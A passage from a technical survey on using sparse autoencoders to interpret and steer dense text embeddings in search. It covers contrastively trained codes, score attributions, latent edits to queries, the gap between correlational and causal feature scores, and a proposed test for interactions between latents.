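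The largest gain was on LIMIT, an artificial test that is easy for keyword search and very hard for single embeddings. Contriever's own scoring placed 2.7 per cent of the relevant documents in the top 20, while scoring with its latents placed 51 per cent. Averaging the token vectors into one embedding probably discards much of the information this test requires, so these results are weak evidence of how much an autoencoder can extract from averaged embeddings.

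Clavié and colleagues also report that a plain dot product of the codes does not work without adjustment. They attribute this to a few latents that fire on nearly everything, much as "the" and "of" appear in nearly every English text. BM25 is designed to discount such terms. *Decoding Dense Embeddings* similarly applies the rarity weights even to the lists of latents shown to people, because the most common latents tend to be abstract and hard to interpret.

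### Training the codes for search

Another remedy for the missing terms is to train the codes themselves to rank documents well. Bouchacourt and Brison (2026), in *Explanations that Transfer*, add a contrastive term to the reconstruction loss,

L = L_rec + λ·L_NCE

where L_NCE is the InfoNCE loss used to train text encoders, but with cosine similarities between sparse codes. It lowers the loss when a query and its relevant document activate the same latents. They trained on 1,400 questions from CURE, a medical collection of about 245,000 texts, and tested on held-out CURE questions and on five other collections. The table gives NDCG@10 in per cent for two of their three encoders, with k = 256.

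| Collection | BGE, original | BGE, codes | Gemini, original | Gemini, codes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CURE (held-out questions) | 53.1 | 60.5 | 52.8 | 59.9 |
| NFCorpus (nutrition) | 38.2 | 35.6 | 42.2 | 37.4 |
| MIRIAD (medical articles) | 77.2 | 73.9 | 84.9 | 80.5 |
| R2MED, bioinformatics | 27.0 | 28.1 | 51.4 | 44.8 |
| R2MED, biology | 12.7 | 10.1 | 32.9 | 26.4 |
| R2MED, medical sciences | 27.8 | 29.1 | 52.5 | 47.9 |

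The codes outperformed the original embeddings on CURE, but in only two of the ten comparisons elsewhere. Most of the gain on CURE comes from the relevance labels rather than from sparsity. Bouchacourt and Brison trained a version with all latents active and no more latents than dimensions. This version scored 7.5 points lower on CURE with BGE without the contrastive term, no better than the original embeddings.

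The latents' labels transferred partly to other collections. A language model predicted whether a latent would fire on a new text, using only a description of the latent written from CURE texts. For BGE with k = 64, the correlation between predicted and actual firing was 0.44 on CURE and between 0.23 and 0.33 on the other collections. A search system can therefore keep working reasonably well on new collections while its explanations become less reliable.

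### Explaining a single score

When a system compares codes, the score is a plain sum over shared latents and each latent's share is exact. Bouchacourt and Brison give the example of a question about how kidney stones affect quality of life. The system ranked a passage that answers it first and an irrelevant one sixth. Multiplying the normalised activations of query and passage gives the contributions of the four latents that differ most between the two passages:

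| Latent | Relevant passage | Irrelevant passage |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of life | 0.30 | 0.18 |
| Kidney stones | 0.24 | 0.17 |
| Kidney disease | 0.02 | 0.07 |
| Pandemic impact | 0.03 | 0 |

These four latents make up about three quarters of each passage's score. The latent "pandemic impact" is probably badly named, since neither the question nor the passage is about a pandemic.

Another example explains a ranking mistake. The question was which laboratory tests newborns need while taking retinoids, a group of drugs related to vitamin A. A passage about acne patients ranked 4th, and the passage with the answer ranked 23rd. The acne passage matched on "laboratory", "retinoids" and "surveillance", although its activation for "infant health" was zero. The passage with the answer gives a schedule of blood tests without using the words "laboratory" or "monitoring", and neither the "laboratory"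 nor the "surveillance" latent fired on it.

Explaining the score of an ordinary search engine is harder, because a list of shared latents omits the terms between different latents. *Decoding Dense Embeddings* tested whether such a list is still useful to people. Annotators saw a query, two passages, and the labels and weighted activations of their latents, and predicted which passage SimLM would rank higher. They were right 90 to 94 per cent of the time. In the most demanding comparison, SimLM had placed an irrelevant passage in its first 1,000 results and missed a relevant one. An annotator who simply chose the more relevant passage would always have been wrong there, but the annotators were right 92 per cent of the time.

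Cai, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Xetrieval*, tested shared latents by intervening on them. They first enrich each training document by having a language model write a summary, a statement of purpose, and a set of questions and answers. Three small networks then learn to predict the embeddings of these texts from the document's embedding. A latent is part of the explanation if it fires on the query and on at least one of the document's four vectors, which are its own embedding and the three predicted ones.

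One query was about Marx's account of profit. An ordinary autoencoder found two shared latents, one for explanations of economic theory and one for detailed explanations in general. The enriched method found latents for wage labour, surplus value and income distribution. The last two fired only on the predicted vectors, not on the document's own embedding, so the fact that they appear in the explanation does not by itself show that they affected the original score.

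To test how shared latents affect similarity, Cai and colleagues removed the directions of latents that fire on both the query and the document from the original document embedding, then measured its cosine with the query again. The similarity fell on all seven test collections, and by more on average than when they removed the same number of shared latents found by an ordinary autoencoder. The similarity rose when they kept only the shared directions, and also when they removed latents that fire on the document but not on the query.

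Much of this follows from the formula. Directions that a query and a document share contribute to the dot product, and deleting unrelated content shortens the document's vector and raises the cosine, as removing C did in the example. The comparison with the ordinary autoencoder is more informative because it shows that the enriched method picks directions that matter more. But deleting a direction is a larger edit than setting its latent to zero. In the first example document, latent A has a value of 0.6, but the embedding's component along A's direction is 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.81, so deleting the direction also removes part of C.

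### Steering a search

The same edits can change what a search returns. As with any edited latent, changing a query latent from f to f′ moves the reconstruction along its direction:

q̂′ = q̂ + (f′ − f)·d

A document's dot product with the query then changes by (f′ − f)(d·x). Raising B from 0.5 to 1 in the example query adds 0.5 × (0.6 × 0.1 + 0.7 × 0.4) = 0.17 to the first document's score, even though B doesn't fire on that document. Steering towards one latent therefore also promotes documents whose active latents have similar directions. Decoding the edited code discards the query's reconstruction error, whereas adding (f′ − f)d to the original embedding keeps it.

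O'Neill and colleagues tested such edits on 50 real literature queries in each of their two fields. For each query, they set one active latent to zero and raised an unrelated, inactive one to a random value of up to 5. They used only latents with label scores above 0.9. A language model then compared the ten papers found before and after the edit, and had to identify the raised or removed latent from five options. As a baseline, another language model rewrote the query in words to make the same change.

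Larger edits are easier to detect, so O'Neill and colleagues compared latent edits with rewriting at equal distance from the original query. At a cosine similarity of 0.75 with the original, accuracy was about 20 per cent higher for latent edits. That is a substantial change to the query, since a vector added at right angles to a query of length 1 must have a length of 0.88 to produce it.

The edits changed the subject of the results in the intended direction, but nobody judged whether the new papers were relevant to the rest of the query, so the experiment doesn't show that users would prefer them. The test also used only the best-labelled latents, which made the task easier than it would be for a typical latent.

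O'Neill and colleagues repeated the test with whole feature families, changing the parent and all its children by the same amount. Accuracy was comparable to that for single latents. Removing a family worked better than rewriting the query, but promoting one did not. They suggest that removing a subject requires removing all its branches, while promoting it does not require promoting every narrow child. The geometry probably contributes too. If a family has six latents at right angles to one another, raising them all by the same amount moves the query 2.4 times as far as raising one, and most of that movement is towards subjects the user didn't ask for.

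*Aligning Sentence Embeddings to Human Concepts via Sparse Autoencoders* applies a similar method to encoders such as E5. It clamps a latent, fixing its value regardless of the text, and reports that this can re-rank search results to suit a user's constraints without retraining the encoder. Clamping to a value v adds (v − f)·d, so the edit is large for a query that lacks the feature and small for one that already has it.

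Cai and colleagues chose latents to edit for each collection rather than for each query. Using 30 per cent of a collection's queries, they selected latents that fire on both a query and a relevant document more often than on both a query and an irrelevant one. They then scaled these latents in the codes of the remaining queries and all documents, decoded the edited codes and searched again. On most collections, weakening the selected latents made retrieval worse, and strengthening them maintained or improved it. Strengthening an equal number of other latents made retrieval worse. The exception was a collection of tweets, which are short and cover so many subjects that they may have few useful latents in common.

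### Why activity is a poor guide to effects

Researchers usually find latents by observation and then intervene on them. In Cai and colleagues' experiment, latents associated with relevant documents also affected retrieval, but an association doesn't guarantee an effect. Guo, Li and Chen (2026) examined this problem in four language models, including GPT-2 and Llama-3.1-8B, in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*.

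Guo and colleagues give a simple case in which regression and editing disagree. Suppose a network has two internal values that are equal on every natural input, and its output depends only on the second. A regression of the output on the first value gives a slope of 1, but changing the first value alone does not change the output. More natural data would not help, because the two values never differ on natural inputs. Guo and colleagues prove more generally that if an edit moves the activations in a direction in which they never vary across the observed inputs, those observations determine neither the size nor the sign of the edit's effect without further assumptions about the network.

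The gradient gives the rate at which the output changes with each internal value, so multiplying it by the size of an edit predicts the edit's effect. Guo and colleagues set single latents to zero and compared the resulting change in the model's answer with predictions from the gradient and from a linear probe, which regresses the output on the latent's activation. The gradient predicted the right sign in 91 to 97 per cent of cases, depending on the model, and the probe did so in 17 to 35 per cent.

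The probe's figures are below 50 per cent partly because Guo and colleagues counted a prediction of zero as wrong. The probe often predicted zero because it used only the last token of the prompt, and many latents fire only on earlier tokens. This failure can't happen with a document embedding, which is a single vector. A more general problem is that the probe's slopes were far too large. Among latents selected for their large slopes, the slope was typically more than 100 times the effect of a small edit.

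In one example, with the prompt "In Turkey, people commonly speak", zeroing the latent with the strongest observational score barely changed the probability of "Turkish". Zeroing the latent ranked 23rd raised that probability from 0.35 to 0.40, though the edit was only a quarter as large.

For similarity scores, the gradient requires no access to the encoder. For a dot product it is simply the other embedding, so the predicted effect of an edit is exact at any size. For a cosine, the gradient with respect to the document is

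∇ₓ cos = q / (‖q‖‖x‖) − cos·x / ‖x‖²

where the second part corrects for the change in length. In the example, it predicts that removing C from the first document raises the cosine by 0.14, and the true rise is 0.07. With D in the document, it predicts a fall of 0.01, and the true fall is 0.11. The signs are right and the sizes are not, because removing a latent entirely is a large edit. Guo and colleagues found the same limit in language models, where the gradient was no longer accurate for most latents once the edit reached five times the latent's highest observed activation. With embeddings one can avoid the approximation, since recomputing a cosine after the edit takes almost no time.

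### Edits that switch other latents on or off

Passing an edited embedding through the autoencoder again can give a misleading picture of what the edit changed. In the earlier abstract, where galaxies and spectroscopy keep dust out of the top two, removing only the galaxy content raises the dust activation from 0 to 0.2, even though the amount of dust content stays the same.

Li (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*, measured how common such switches are in small Pythia language models. Li set one latent to zero in one layer, ran the model on to the next layer and applied that layer's TopK autoencoder. In five pairs of published autoencoders, this changed the set of active latents in 74 to 89 per cent of cases. Reducing the latent by a tenth changed the set in 19 to 25 per cent. The latents that switched on or off accounted for 73 to 84 per cent of the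 squared change in the codes. With a ReLU autoencoder, whose latents increase continuously from zero, the latents that switched accounted for about 5 per cent.

These switches are frequent because many latents lie close to the cut-off. Predicting the change therefore requires estimating the new pre-activation of every latent, including the inactive ones, and then selecting the top k again. For one pair of autoencoders, the median error with this method was 12 per cent of the size of the true change, compared with 74 per cent when the original selection was kept.

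The more accurate predictions of the code gave less accurate predictions of the model's behaviour. Li inserted both sets of predicted codes into the model and measured its preference for the verb form that agrees with the subject. The average error was 0.285 with a new selection of latents, 0.146 with the original selection, and 0.237 when predicting no change. When one latent replaces another, the decoded vector changes by at least roughly the size of the cut-off, even if the activation hardly moves. Inside the model, a change in the reconstruction error cancels most of this jump, but Li's test kept the reconstruction error fixed.

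The same can happen with embeddings whenever someone decodes a re-selected code and ignores the error. To predict a search score, one should add the edit to the original embedding and score the result. The pre-activations are a better guide than the active set to what the edit did to the latents, because they change smoothly. Adding δ·d changes the pre-activation of latent j by δ(wⱼ·d), where wⱼ is the latent's encoder row. This also applies to the edited latent, whose encoder row can differ considerably from its direction, so raising it by 1 and encoding again may not raise its measured activation by 1. O'Neill and colleagues also tried adjusting the code repeatedly until the activations after re-encoding came close to the intended ones.

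### Testing two latents together

The earlier definition of an interaction between edits translates directly into a test. One edits the first latent, the second and both, and calculates

I = y(both) − y(A alone) − y(B alone) + y(neither)

for some output y. The table applies this to latents A and C in a document with A at 0.6, C at 0.7 and D at 0.8, and the same query as before.

| Edit to the document | Dot product with the query | Cosine with the query |
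|---|---|---|
| None | 0.818 | 0.63 |
| Remove A | 0.308 | 0.29 |
| Remove C | 0.510 | 0.52 |
| Remove both | 0 | 0 |
| Interaction I | 0 | −0.18 |

Two latents on the same side of a dot product never interact, but under cosine similarity they do, because each changes the vector length that divides the other's contribution. Latents on opposite sides interact even under a dot product. For example, removing B from the query and C from the document gives I = 0.48 − 0.648 − 0.51 + 0.818 = 0.14, which is the B–C term in the first table.

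These values follow from the directions and the activations, so measuring them reveals nothing new about the embedding model, but they are useful for checking code and explaining a ranking. The effects of two edits on a document's rank may not add up, even when their effects on its score do. For example, the document may stay in the first ten results after either edit but drop out after both.

Learning whether the encoder itself combines two subjects requires changing the texts. No study described here has done this for pairs of latents on document embeddings, but the design is simple:

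1. Choose pairs of latents that the feature graph connects, and for each a control pair with similar firing rates and no edge. Check that every latent fires when its subject is present, which Bal found is not guaranteed even for latents with the right direction.
2. Write four versions of, say, 200 abstracts, containing neither subject, only the first, only the second, and both. Keep the length the same by replacing a sentence on a subject with a neutral one.
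3. Embed all four versions and compute v = x(both) − x(A alone) − x(B alone) + x(neither) for each abstract. If the encoder adds the two subjects together, v is zero.
4. Repeat this with paraphrases of the four versions to measure how much v varies with wording alone.

The control pairs are necessary because scaling embeddings to length 1 makes v differ from zero even when the subjects are unrelated. Only an excess over the controls is evidence of a real interaction.

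The length of v depends heavily on wording, so it is better to project v onto a direction chosen in advance, such as that of a latent for the combined subject. For example, in a graph with latents for exoplanets, gravitational lensing, and planets found by lensing, the encoder row of the third is a natural choice. If the encoder treats the combination as a subject of its own, this latent's pre-activation should rise by more in texts with both subjects than the sum of its increases for each subject alone. The latent would then be a document-level equivalent of the "appellant" and "Estonia" latents in language models, which fire almost only when several others do. The pre-activation is again a safer output than the activation. With TopK, a latent that falls just below the cut-off for each subject alone may fire when both are present, giving a positive I even though the pre-activations add up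 exactly.

Averaging I over the abstracts gives the size of the interaction. If the standard deviation between abstracts is 0.10, the standard error over 200 abstracts is 0.007, so an average of 0.02 above the controls would be fairly convincing for a single pair. Testing hundreds of pairs requires the same false-discovery control as testing edges.

Edited texts can read unnaturally, which may affect their embeddings. For example, a sentence about lensing may fit in a paper on exoplanets but not in one on stellar dust. Using several base subjects and several wordings for each pair reduces this risk. It takes less work to find existing abstracts that fall into the four groups and match them on year, length and subfield, but that evidence is observational and has the weaknesses that Guo and colleagues describe.
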